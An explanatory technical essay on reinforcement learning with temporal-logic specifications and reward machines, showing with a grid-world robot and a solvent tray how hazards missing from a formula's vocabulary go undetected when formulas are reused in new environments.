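# Hazards missing from a specification's vocabulary in new reinforcement-learning environments

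## How a logical formula tells a learning agent what to do

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns how to act by trying things out and collecting numerical rewards. Usually a programmer writes the rewards by hand. Some researchers prefer to write a logical formula, such as "reach the goal and never touch lava", and let software turn it into rewards. The formula refers to the world only through a fixed list of true-or-false statements. If the agent is moved to a new environment with a danger that none of these statements describes, it can satisfy the formula while injuring someone. How this happens depends on how information about the environment reaches the formula.

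### The environment, the agent and its rewards

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a tuple (S, A, r, p, γ). For a robot on a floor divided into squares, a state records which square the robot occupies and anything else in the scene that can change. S is the set of all states, and A is the set of actions, here moves north, south, east and west. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A move north succeeds with probability 1 on a dry floor, but on a slippery floor it could leave the robot in any of several squares. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

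The reward function r assigns a number to each transition. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The discount factor γ (0 < γ ≤ 1) sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives one step later is worth 0.9. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected discounted return, which is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over runs. It does not know p in advance, so it has to learn by acting and observing what follows.

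Choosing r is difficult. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a warehouse robot that must carry boxes without hitting anything. Its programmer has to decide how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to the reward for a delivery, and when to give each. These decisions mix up what the robot should accomplish with which rewards will help it learn. For some tasks, no reward function based only on the current state and action will work. If the robot must go to a place and then return to its start, the right reward for a square along the way depends on which leg of the trip the robot is on, and the current state and action don't include that information. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the alternative of writing the warehouse task as "Eventually g AND Always NOT o", where g marks the target location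 and o an obstacle.

### Formulas about time

That line belongs to linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about how events unfold. Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, credit it to Pnueli's work of 1977; its first use was in verifying reactive systems, programs that respond continually to their surroundings. The smallest parts of a formula are atomic propositions, basic statements that are either true or false in a given state, such as "the agent is on lava". The finite set of propositions that a formula may use is its vocabulary. AND, OR and NOT combine propositions within a single moment, and temporal operators connect one moment with others:

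- F p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later step.
- G p, "always p": p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it.

"Reach the goal, avoid lava" then becomes F goal AND G NOT lava. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, starts a formula for FrozenLake, a standard test grid, with the same two clauses, but with holes in place of lava. A close variant, NOT lava U goal, requires the agent to stay off lava until it reaches the goal and sets no conditions after that.

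Standard LTL applies to infinite runs, where no finite stretch of good behaviour can establish G NOT lava, because the agent could still step on lava later. In *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) therefore use only formulas that a finite number of steps can make permanently true, and they give "NOT q until p" as an example of a prohibition that meets this restriction. Bacchiani keeps G but evaluates formulas only on finite runs, so "always" means "at every step until the episode ends". Most reach-and-avoid tasks do end, so the finite reading fits them well, and the lava formula makes sense under it as written.

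### From a state to a verdict

In an example grid, a robot can cross clean floor from its start to the goal in 6 steps, and some of the other squares contain lava. A designer writes the formula F goal AND G NOT lava for this grid, which is the source environment. The formula's vocabulary is {goal, lava}.

A formula contains no squares or coordinates, so a labelling function L connects it to the grid by mapping each state to its label set, the set of propositions true in that state. Clean floor gets the empty set {}, the goal square gets {goal} and a lava square gets {lava}. No square in this grid is both goal and lava, so the label set {goal, lava} never occurs. In practice, L is a set of detectors that someone has to supply. Toro Icarte and colleagues compare them with the object detectors of computer vision. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) write in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that nearly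 all deep reinforcement-learning methods that use formal languages rely on labelling functions that people designed by hand around the simulator.

As the robot moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, L produces the sequence L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, which is the trace of the run. Six steps across clean floor pass through seven states, so the trace is

{}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {goal}.

The last set contains goal, which makes F goal true. No set contains lava, which makes G NOT lava true. Both halves hold, so the run satisfies the formula. Now suppose the robot cuts a corner and touches lava on its third step:

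{}, {}, {}, {lava}, {}, {}, {goal}.

F goal is still true, but the fourth set makes G NOT lava false, so the run violates the formula even though the robot reached the goal. Bacchiani describes labels as "the only channel" by which a specification can refer to what happens inside the decision process, so two runs with the same trace get the same verdict, whatever else differs between them.

A run scores 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. A policy can produce different runs when moves or choices involve chance, so its score is the probability that a run satisfies the formula. This score doesn't account for delay, as an example from Jothimurugan and colleagues shows. An agent has two options. The first leads straight to the desired state half the time and to a dead end the other half. The second leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the desired state with some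 small probability ε at every step. For the formula "eventually reach the desired state", the first option scores 0.5 and the second scores 1, however long the wait. A discounted reward for being in the desired state can rank the second option lower if ε is small enough, because waiting reduces the return but not the probability of satisfaction.

### The formula as a three-state automaton

Checking a finished trace is enough to grade a run, but a learning agent also needs to track its progress during the run. Software therefore compiles the formula into a finite automaton, a device with a finite set of states and a rule for moving between them as each label set comes in. Every finite-trace formula has a deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, a result that *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) attributes to De Giacomo and Vardi. In the worst case, the automaton's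 size is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, according to Alechina and Logan's course slides, *Lecture 2*. The automaton for the lava task needs only three states: "pending", "done" and "failed". It starts in "pending", and from there each label set leads to one next state.

| Label set | Next state under F goal AND G NOT lava | Next state under NOT lava U goal |
|---|---|---|
| {} | pending | pending |
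| {goal} | done | done |
| {lava} | failed | failed |
| {goal, lava} | failed | done |

"Failed" is permanent under both formulas, since nothing the robot does later can undo contact with lava. "Done" is permanent under NOT lava U goal, but under F goal AND G NOT lava, a robot that reached the goal, kept driving and hit lava would move the automaton from "done" to "failed". Brindise and colleagues, who track formulas with the three values true, false and open, call a formula true only when no continuation of the run could reverse that. By that standard, the formula with G stays open at the goal for as long as the robot might drive on. In the lava grid, the run stops at the goal and no square is both goal and lava, so the two formulas agree on every run.

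The automaton updates at every step of the environment. Suppose the robot is in state s and the automaton in state q. The robot takes an action, the environment moves to a new state s′, the labelling function returns L(s′), and the automaton's transition rule δ gives its next state, q′ = δ(q, L(s′)). The pair (s′, q′) is a state of a larger Markov decision process, the product of the environment and the automaton. On the clean run, the automaton's state is "pending" until the last step, when it becomes "done". On the run that cuts the corner, it becomes "failed" at the third step and stays there whether or not the robot reaches the goal.

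Because the policy chooses actions from the pair of environment state and automaton state, it has the memory that an ordinary reward function lacks, and standard learning algorithms apply to the product without modification. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, point out that one can update the automaton's state from the labels at each step instead of building the full product. Bacchiani tracks the same information by rewriting the formula during the run so that it always expresses what remains to be met. A square with neither the goal nor lava leaves F goal AND G NOT lava unchanged, reaching the goal reduces it to G NOT lava, and entering lava reduces it to "false".

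### Reward machines

Add payments to such an automaton and the result is a reward machine, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed as a way of showing the agent the structure of its reward function instead of hiding it. In the later and cleaner definition of 2020, a simple reward machine over a vocabulary P is a tuple (U, u₀, T, δᵤ, δᵣ):

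- U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the one in which the machine starts, and T is a separate set of terminal states that end the episode.
- δᵤ gives the next machine state from the current one and a label set, so it maps U × 2^P to U ∪ T, where 2^P is the set of all subsets of P.
- δᵣ gives a number, the reward, from the same two inputs.

For the lava task, U = {pending}, u₀ = pending and T = {done, failed}. The transitions δᵤ are those in the middle column of the table. The reward δᵣ(pending, {goal}) is 1, and δᵣ is 0 for the other three label sets. A robot that touches lava therefore gets no reward and cannot try again within the episode. Some designers penalize failure. Alechina and Logan suggest a reward of 1 for ending in an accepting state and minus infinity for ending in a rejecting one.

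The machine gives its reward on arrival, so when γ is below 1 an early arrival yields a higher return than a late one, although both satisfy the formula. For runs of a fixed length H, Jothimurugan and colleagues remove this discrepancy by withholding the reward until step H and then giving 1 if the run has satisfied the formula. Every successful run then receives its reward at the same step, so the policy with the highest expected return is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

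The running example in the 2020 paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues includes a hazard. A robot fetches coffee in an office with fragile decorations, and it breaks any decoration it steps on. The vocabulary has a symbol for decorations. When that symbol becomes true, the reward machine moves to a terminal state and gives no reward, so an optimal policy goes around the decorations.

A simple reward machine gives fixed rewards that depend only on the machine state and the label set. In the general form, δᵣ assigns each machine state a reward function over S × A × S, so the reward may depend on any detail of the environment's state, including details for which the vocabulary has no proposition. For example, a designer could penalize the robot for using energy without adding an "energy" proposition. Transitions between machine states still depend only on labels. The machine for the lava task is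 simple, as is any machine that follows Alechina and Logan's method for turning a formula into rewards.

### The same formula in a grid with solvent

The robot now moves to a second grid, the target environment, while the formula, the labelling function and the reward machine stay the same. Using one task description in several places is common. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025), for instance, trains a single policy on many pairings of reward machines with grid layouts. In the target grid, the 6-step route to the goal is still available, but an open tray of solvent lies on it. If the robot drives through the tray, fumes escape and injure people nearby. The robot is unharmed and can carry on to the goal. A detour over clean floor takes 10 steps. Neither route touches lava.

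The vocabulary is still {goal, lava}. Lava has a proposition, a detector and a transition to "failed", but solvent has none of these. When the robot is in the tray, the labelling function returns {}, as it does for clean floor, and the machine stays in "pending".

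## What it means for a hazard to be missing from the vocabulary

An unnamed hazard is a source of harm in the environment that no proposition in the vocabulary refers to. A hazard without its own proposition, such as the solvent tray, can still show up in the trace through its effects. If the vocabulary included "someone is injured" but no proposition for solvent, {injured} would enter the trace once the fumes had hurt somebody, and G NOT injured would forbid the run through the tray. An exact definition has to allow for such indirect effects.

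The following definition is original. Take any run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ on which the hazard does harm. For each state sₜ, let sₜ° be the same state without the hazard and without the harm it has done, and with the robot in the same place. The hazard is unnamed if

L(sₜ) = L(sₜ°) at every step t of every such run.

Here L gives the correct labels, because a faulty detector is a separate problem. When the robot is in the tray, removing the solvent and its fumes leaves a robot on clean floor, and both states are labeled {}. Later states contain an injured person, but their labels, {} on the way to the goal and {goal} at the end, also stay the same when the injury is removed. The solvent is therefore unnamed. If "injured" were in the vocabulary, the equation would fail from the moment of the injury.

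Designers sometimes leave things out of a vocabulary on purpose. Bozkurt (2024), in *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, recommends leaving the positions of task-irrelevant objects out of an agent's symbolic description, even if they would help predict what the agent observes next. Including them complicates specifications and makes controllers harder to verify. This is sensible advice for the source grid, which contains no solvent, and a designer who followed it would have no proposition for solvent.

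### Same trace, same verdict

The harmful 6-step run in the target grid has the same trace as the clean 6-step run in the source grid:

- Source grid, over clean floor: {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {goal}
- Target grid, through the solvent: {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {goal}

If two runs have the same trace, every LTL formula over the vocabulary has the same truth value on both. For infinite runs this is almost true by definition, since *Advanced Model Checking* (Katoen, 2009), a set of lecture slides on software verification, defines a run as satisfying a formula exactly when its trace does. Induction on the structure of the formula shows why this holds and also covers finite runs. It proves the slightly stronger claim that at each step i, a formula is true on one run exactly when it is true on the other.

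- An atomic proposition p is true at step i when p belongs to the label set at step i, and the two runs have the same label set there.
- The truth of NOT φ or φ AND ψ at step i depends only on the truth of φ and ψ at step i. If the runs agree on the parts, they agree on the whole.
- X φ, "next φ", is true at step i when φ is true at step i + 1. The traces have the same length, so either both runs have a next step or neither does, and they agree on φ there.
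- φ U ψ is true at step i when ψ is true at some step j ≥ i and φ is true at every step from i up to j − 1. Since the runs agree on φ and ψ at every step, any j that works for one works for the other.

The remaining operators are abbreviations. F φ means "true U φ", and G φ means "NOT F NOT φ". Every formula is built from finitely many of these pieces, so the claim holds for every formula. Taking i = 0 gives the result for whole runs.

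The proof also applies to runs from different environments, like the two runs above, provided that their labels use the same propositions. Katoen also gives a version for whole systems, in which two finite systems with the same set of traces satisfy the same LTL formulas.

Software verification has the same limitation, even when no learning is involved. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) describes two processes that take turns in a "critical section", a piece of code that only one of them may run at a time. The vocabulary has one proposition per process, which is true when that process is in its critical section. A state where both processes are idle therefore gets the same label set, {}, as a state where both are waiting to enter. A designer needs another proposition to say directly that a waiting process must eventually get its turn.

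### What rewriting the formula can and cannot do

Suppose the designer finds out about the tray but keeps the vocabulary {goal, lava}. Any new formula that rejects the 6-step run through the solvent also rejects the clean 6-step run in the source grid, because the two runs have the same trace.

The designer could try to exploit the length of the detour. It takes 10 steps, so a formula could require that the robot not reach the goal before step 10. This rejects the short run through the tray, at the price of rejecting the short clean run too. But the robot can drive through the tray and then spend four steps going back and forth between two clean squares before it enters the goal. That run has the trace of the detour, ten empty sets followed by {goal}. So even within the target grid, no formula over {goal, lava} accepts the detour and rejects every run through the solvent. (This argument is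 original, as is the next one.)

A formula either accepts all runs that share a trace or rejects them all. It can therefore reject every harmful run and no others only if no harmful run shares its trace with a harmless one. If some do share a trace, the designer has to choose between accepting harmful runs and rejecting harmless ones.

LTL may lack a suitable formula even when this condition is met. Suppose a pump releases gas at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, unless the robot is holding down a lid at that moment. The vocabulary includes "lid", and a run is harmless exactly when "lid" is true at every even step, so the traces contain all the information needed. LTL still cannot express this requirement. *Temporalized logics and automata for time granularity* cites a 1983 result by Wolper that linear temporal logic has no formula for "P holds on every even point". *Languages recognised by finite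 semigroups, and their generalisations* (2020) states that, for finite traces, LTL can define exactly the "star-free" sets, which can be described using complements but without an operation for "repeat this any number of times". *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the corresponding result for infinite traces.

This second obstacle matters only when runs have no maximum length. If every run has seven states and the vocabulary has two propositions, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible traces, and a very long formula could list each acceptable one. Such a list would not help with the tray, because its harmful runs have the same traces as harmless ones.

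At the other extreme, a vocabulary can always have as many propositions as there are states, as *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) notes in presenting a method for learning a labelling function together with a reward machine. With one proposition per state, a trace identifies every state of its run, and every hazard in that environment is named. But propositions for individual states of the source grid have no meaning in a target grid with different states, so a formula that uses them is no use there.

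### How far the result extends to reward machines

The result holds in full for simple reward machines, whose rewards depend only on the machine state and the label set. The machine starts both runs in u₀ and receives the same label sets, so it passes through the same machine states and gives the same rewards. The same reasoning applies to the definition in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), where the reward depends on the machine states before and after a transition.

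But reward machines can distinguish some traces that LTL cannot. Toro Icarte and colleagues say they have the expressive power of regular languages, which include repeating patterns. A machine that alternates between an "even" state and an "odd" state can check the lid at every second step, which solves the pump problem. It doesn't solve the solvent problem, because it still can't tell two identical traces apart.

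The general form of reward machine, whose rewards may depend on the full state, is a real exception. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that even a machine with a single state can express any reward function r(s, a, s′), so a designer who knows about the tray can subtract 1 when the robot enters it. Take γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The 10-step detour then has a return of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. On the 6-step route the goal contributes 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, but the robot enters the tray before it reaches the goal, so discounting reduces the penalty by less than it reduces the reward, and the total is negative. The optimal policy takes the detour. (The calculation is original.)

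This exception has limits. The machine still cannot move to "failed" when the robot enters the tray, because only labels drive its transitions. The designer also has to know about the tray to write the penalty, which is added to the formula rather than implied by it.

### Five other defects and their repairs

A robot can mishandle solvent, for example by driving through it, even when the vocabulary has a suitable proposition. The right repair depends on what went wrong.

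| Defect | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is unnamed | The vocabulary is {goal, lava}, and the tray gets {} | Add a proposition and a detector for solvent |
| The formula does not use an available proposition | The vocabulary includes "solvent", but the formula is still F goal AND G NOT lava | Add G NOT solvent to the formula |
| The detector is wrong | The formula forbids solvent, but the detector misses trays in poor light | Improve the detector |
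| The proposition is too coarse | The only relevant proposition is "liquid", which is true of both solvent and water | Replace it with separate propositions for the two |
| The agent's sensors cannot register the danger | The labels are right, but solvent looks like clean floor on the robot's camera | Add a sensor, or have the robot ask for help |
| The formula has the wrong temporal structure | F NOT solvent, which requires only one moment off the solvent | Change F to G |

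A designer can start by comparing the trace of a run through the tray with the trace of the same movements over clean floor. If the traces differ, a new formula over the same propositions may be enough. If they are the same, either the detector has failed or the vocabulary has no proposition for the hazard, and changing the formula won't help.

Errors in temporal structure are common. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, found that translating English into formulas was "fraught with errors", more so than its other types of question. Even correct answers could hide a misconception. Some people wrote "x until y, and eventually y", though "eventually y" is redundant because "until" already requires y to happen. Someone who doesn't know this could write NOT lava U goal without realizing that it requires the robot to reach the goal.

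Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) consider faulty detectors in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, distinguishing the true labelling function from an estimate that the agent forms with imperfect sensors. In their example, a robot receives a reward of 1 for taking coffee to an office without hitting obstacles. The estimate wrongly places an obstacle on the coffee square and adds an office that doesn't exist. On a run that really succeeds, a reward machine that uses the estimated labels registers an obstacle and gives no reward. No reward machine over the same three propositions can reproduce the true reward from these estimates because, as with the solvent, the labels lack the necessary information.

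Their algorithm handles this by updating the probability of each proposition as new measurements arrive and treating a proposition as true once its probability reaches 0.5. Better measurements therefore give better labels. But they would not reveal the solvent in the target grid, because {} is already the correct label for the tray and the algorithm has no probability of "solvent" to update.

Removing the solvent changes the label from {liquid} to {} if the vocabulary has a coarse proposition such as "liquid", whereas removing an unnamed hazard leaves the label unchanged. The formula can then keep the robot out of the solvent by forbidding all liquids, but this also rules out harmless routes through water. Splitting the proposition, which software can sometimes do automatically, allows those routes again. A proposition such as "floor" is too coarse to give any protection if it is true of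 every square, with or without a tray on it, because the solvent is still unnamed.

When an agent's sensors are inadequate, the task may name the danger correctly but the agent cannot perceive it. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) simulates a colour-blind agent that must collect green objects and avoid red ones. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues give the example of a driving agent that trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, situations with and without an ambulance look the same to it, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More training in the simulator cannot fix this. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use feedback from an observer who perceives the full situation to train a second model. This model predicts where the agent's actions may be unacceptable,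 so that the agent can ask for help there. The method works only if the dangerous situations correlate with something the agent can perceive, such as the size of a vehicle.

An unnamed hazard may be perfectly visible to the agent. The robot's camera could show the tray clearly and its policy could take the image as input, but none of its rewards depend on whether it drives through. A person can repair this by adding a proposition, a vision-language model may be able to supply the missing label, and some formulas forbid anything unfamiliar. Learning the vocabulary from rewards is less promising. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train a network to find both the symbols and the machine from observations and rewards, with the correct number of symbols given in advance. If the tray and clean floor always bring the same rewards, though, a separate symbol for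 solvent does not improve the network's predictions, so nothing in the training favours one. (This inference is original; their experiments do not test it.)

### Some hard cases for the definition

Suppose a new environment contains acid, and the "lava" detector learned to recognise lava by its heat. Cold acid does not trigger the detector, so it gets the label {}. That label is correct, so cold acid is an unnamed hazard. Hot acid triggers the detector and gets {lava}, so the formula keeps the robot away from it. Whether hot acid is unnamed depends on what the designer means by "lava". If the word means molten rock, the correct label is {} and hot acid is unnamed. In that case the robot is protected only by the detector's error, and a more accurate detector would remove the protection. If "lava" means any surface hot enough to damage the robot, {lava} is the correct label and hot acid is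 a named hazard. The formula gives the same result under both meanings because it depends only on the label the detector returns.

Some hazards are harmful only in combination. Suppose bleach and acid are harmless separately but release toxic gas when they are on the same square. A vocabulary with propositions for both chemicals doesn't need one for the gas, because G NOT (bleach AND acid) rejects exactly the runs in which the robot enters such a square. Neither chemical is unnamed under the definition, because removing either one changes {bleach, acid} to a smaller set. If only bleach has a proposition, removing the acid leaves {bleach} unchanged, so the acid is unnamed. The designer can still prevent contact with the gas by forbidding all contact with bleach, even where there is no acid.

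A hazard can also depend on history. Suppose now that the chemicals are on separate squares, and that gas forms only if the robot drives through bleach and later carries it into acid on its wheels. The opposite order is harmless. Two possible traces are:

- Harmful: {}, {bleach}, {acid}, {goal}
- Harmless: {}, {acid}, {bleach}, {goal}

The two traces differ, so a formula can separate them, but a simple prohibition cannot. *Flavours of Sequential Information Flow* (2021) proves that two traces satisfy the same formulas of the form G ψ, where ψ contains no temporal operators, exactly when the same label sets occur in both, in any order. The designer needs to put one temporal operator inside another, as in G (NOT bleach OR G NOT acid), which means that once the robot has touched bleach it must never touch acid. A hazard that depends on history therefore counts as named if each of its parts has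 a proposition. If bleach had none, both traces would contain one {acid} and otherwise only {} and {goal}. A harmful run could then have the same trace as one in which the robot drove through acid with clean wheels.

### Why a 100% satisfaction rate is uninformative

Suppose a tester runs the trained robot 1,000 times in the grid with the solvent, and every run satisfies F goal AND G NOT lava. This result has probability 1 whether the policy always drives through the tray or always takes the detour, because the satisfaction rate is an average of verdicts and the verdict is 1 on either route. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses does not change their relative odds. A tester who thought the two policies equally likely before the test should still think so afterwards, and a million more runs would not change that. (This argument is original.)

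The satisfaction rate gives information about an unnamed hazard only if the hazard keeps the robot from finishing its task. If the solvent also disabled the robot's motors, for example, runs through the tray would end before the goal and lower the rate, so a rate of 100% would be evidence that the robot had stayed out of the tray.

The feedback that Ramakrishnan and colleagues collect is more useful in this respect because a single report of unacceptable behaviour is enough to expose a blind spot. Many reports of acceptable behaviour do not prove that a situation is safe, because other real situations may look the same to the agent. Formula verdicts can never supply a report of unacceptable behaviour involving the solvent, however many runs are evaluated. A tester has to get one from a source that does not depend on the vocabulary, such as a person who watches the runs or a medical check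 on the people nearby.

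## Why reusing a formula in a new environment exposes missing hazards

A designer has good reason to reuse F goal AND G NOT lava in the grid with solvent, because hand-written rewards often need adjusting when the environment changes and a formula seems to avoid this. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, compare specifying behaviour to programming, with the environment as the input, the reward function as the program and the policy as the output. They want one program that works on every input and argue that formulas come closer to this than rewards do.

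### The case for reuse

In the paper's main example, an agent chooses between two actions. Action a₁ takes it through a bad state, such as a collision with a wall, for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ usually takes it through an ordinary state to the goal, but with slip probability p it lands in another bad state and stays there forever. The designer wants the agent to maximise its chance of reaching the goal without entering any bad state. That chance is 0 under a₁ and 1 − p under a₂, so a₂ is the right choice whenever p is less than 1.

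Suppose the designer tries to get this behaviour from rewards, with 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, and γ = 0.8. Counting the first step after the choice as undiscounted, the expected returns are:

- a₁: 0.8 − r
- a₂: 0.8(1 − p) − pr(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr

So a₂ has the higher return when r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. At p = 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. Littman and colleagues note that r below −0.48 would technically work, but this amounts to rewarding the agent for bumping into things.

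The inequality, which they don't write out, also shows that between these two cases the necessary penalty rises to 0.48 at p = 0.15, and that from p = 0.2 onwards no penalty is large enough. A designer who settled on r = 0.2 for a floor with p = 0.1 would therefore get the wrong action on a slightly more slippery floor. This happens because discounted rewards count expected visits to bad states, while the designer cares only whether there are any visits. Action a₁ brings one visit and a₂ brings 5p on average, after discounting. Once 5p reaches 1, a larger penalty hurts a₂ at least as much as a₁.

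The formula NOT b U g, where b marks bad states and g the goal, expresses this directly. Every run under a₁ violates it, and a run under a₂ satisfies it with probability 1 − p. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfaction takes a₂ at every slip probability below 1, and the designer has no number to adjust. (A later passage in the paper names a₁ as the formula's choice. This must be a slip, because a₁ always passes through a bad state.)

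Littman and colleagues say the formula succeeds because it records whether the agent has already entered a bad state, which allows a penalty to apply to the first visit only. A reward machine also records this, so the example is not evidence against rewards in general.

Ordinary LTL is hard to use in learning. Suppose the task is "always stay in the good state". If an action keeps the agent there with probability 1 at each step, the agent is certain to satisfy the formula. If the probability is 0.9999, the agent will eventually leave, so it has no chance of satisfying the formula. No fixed number of trials can reliably distinguish these two cases. Littman and colleagues therefore propose geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), in which each temporal operator has a constant chance of expiring at every step. "Always" then means "until the operator expires". With a 10% chance of expiry per step,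 the 0.9999 action satisfies the formula with probability of about 0.999. In the earlier example, a₂ is still the better action because a₁ fails no matter how soon the operator expires.

"Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL" tests one formula in two 25-square grids. The formula requires the agent to reach red without touching blue, and then to reach green. In the second grid, blue squares form a partial wall between red and green. The agent goes around the wall to reach red, then straight through it to reach green, because the formula bans blue only until the agent reaches red. Both runs satisfy the formula. Whether the designer would be happy with the second depends on why blue was off limits, which the formula doesn't specify.

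### The argument against, premise by premise

Only the slip probability changes in the example with a₁ and a₂. The bad states are the same states throughout, and they keep their label. The grid with solvent differs from its source in another way, which leads to an argument against relying on a reused formula (this formulation is original):

1. In the source environment, every run that satisfies the formula is acceptable.
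2. This is true because of which dangers the source contains.
3. The target contains a danger that the source does not.
4. The labelling function gives the states involving this danger labels that the formula permits.
5. Therefore, a run in the target can satisfy the formula and still be unacceptable.

If the agent can pass through the danger and still finish its task, the conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premises 1 and 2 explain why the designer trusted the formula.

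Premise 1 is true of the source grid, where lava is the only danger. A real designer can rarely know this, because they see only the runs that a trained policy produces, which are a small part of what the formula permits. Suppose the source also had a solvent tray in a far corner, away from the 6-step route. The robot would never go near it, and the formula would seem adequate. If someone then moved the goal to the other side of the tray, the robot might drive through it, even though the new layout adds no new objects. Premise 1 would be false here, but the formula would be no safer to reuse.

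Premise 2 holds for vocabularies that list causes of harm, such as lava, but it is weaker for vocabularies that list the harms themselves. G NOT injured should transfer much better if its injury detector works in every environment. However, it would not protect the furniture, and the agent needs real or simulated injuries to learn which actions cause them. The proposition b in the example from Littman and colleagues is more general still. If b means "anything bad", NOT b U g is adequate in every environment by definition. But someone then has to decide which states are bad in each new environment, so the labelling function depends on the environment as the formula did before.

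Premise 3 is a factual claim about the target, and it is often false. For example, a more slippery floor or a new arrangement of the lava adds no new kind of danger. But a target can contain a new danger without containing any new objects. A solvent tray injures nobody in a sealed, empty building but injures people in an occupied one. A designer who checked the occupied building for unfamiliar objects would not find any.

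Premise 4 would be false if the lava detector responded to solvent, as it did to hot acid. It doesn't, so the tray's label is {}, which the formula permits. Someone may have to build new detectors for the target, and might notice the tray while doing so. But a person whose job is to supply detectors for "goal" and "lava" can do that job correctly without mentioning solvent.

Reuse can expose a defect even when every hazard has a proposition. NOT lava U goal works as well as the original formula in the source grid, but if the goal in a new grid is in lava, the formula allows the robot to drive into it. The formula has to reject harmful traces that the source grid could never produce.

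A formula that is adequate in the source environment will also be adequate in the target if two conditions hold. Whether a run is harmful must depend only on its trace, in the same way in both environments, and the formula must reject every harmful trace. The slip example meets both conditions, since the only harm is entering a state labelled b. The grid with solvent fails the first, because a trace that was harmless in the source can belong to a harmful run in the target.

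### What "environment-independent" means

Littman and colleagues' thesis is correct, but it covers less than its name suggests. Whether a trace satisfies a formula does not depend on the environment. The formula also ranks policies by their probability of satisfying it, so the designer has no penalties to retune when the transition probabilities change. This is an advantage over the rewards in their example.

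An agent may do worse when a formula is reused in a new environment. For example, the best achievable probability of satisfying the formula falls from 0.9 to 0.7 when the slip probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3. A policy learned in one environment may also fail in another. Most importantly for unnamed hazards, the labels may not cover what matters in the new environment. In the programming comparison, the input is an environment together with its labelling function, and the program is correct only for inputs whose labels cover the dangers.

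Rewards written in terms of goal and lava would miss the solvent too, so reuse is not a reason to prefer them. They may have one accidental benefit, though. Littman and colleagues complain that designers often have to try several reward structures in the target environment and train the agent again each time. This is expensive, but it gives the designer several chances to watch the robot drive through the tray. A formula that needs no adjustment takes those chances away. (This point is speculative.)

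### Training again with the same formula

The simplest way to reuse a formula is to keep both it and the labelling function, and train the agent in the target environment. The agent then learns how the environment affects its labels and rewards. On a slippery floor, for example, it learns to keep some distance from lava. In the grid with solvent, it learns that the route through the tray reaches the goal in 6 steps. The injuries change neither the labels nor the rewards, so more training doesn't teach the agent to prevent them.

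Training could even make things worse. A policy from the source environment might take the 10-step detour by accident, because it learned to turn at a certain square. Further training could replace this habit with the shorter route.

### Policies that follow unseen formulas

Other methods train one policy on many tasks and then give it a new formula without further training, which researchers call zero-shot execution. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) describes several. LTL2Action (Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2021) feeds the formula's structure into a neural network and rewrites the formula as the run proceeds. LTL-Transfer (Liu and colleagues, 2024) is one of several methods that split a task into subtasks and complete them one at a time.

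DeepLTL turns the formula into an automaton and finds the paths through it that satisfy the formula. Each path becomes a sequence of steps, and each step lists label sets to reach and label sets to avoid. In training, the agent gets a random sequence and receives a reward of 1 for completing it, −1 for entering a label set it should avoid, and 0 otherwise. The lava task has one step, which is to reach {goal} while avoiding any label set containing lava. Entering the tray gives a reward of 0, the same as entering a clean square.

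Jackermeier and Abate also want the agent to finish quickly, and they accept a slightly lower probability of satisfying the formula. In the grid with solvent, this preference for speed favours the 6-step route. Their concern for safety covers only hazards in the formula. In one of their examples, the agent may go to either green or yellow but must never touch blue, and it should choose yellow because that is safer, meaning that the agent is less likely to touch blue.

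DeepLTL was tested on formulas absent from its training, in three environments. In LetterWorld, the propositions are letters scattered over a 7 × 7 grid. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot drives among coloured zones. Both layouts are random. FlatWorld has zones that can overlap, and Guo and colleagues point out that its layout is fixed. On 16 complex tasks across the three environments, DeepLTL's success rates ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, while LTL2Action's ranged from 0.07 to 1.00.

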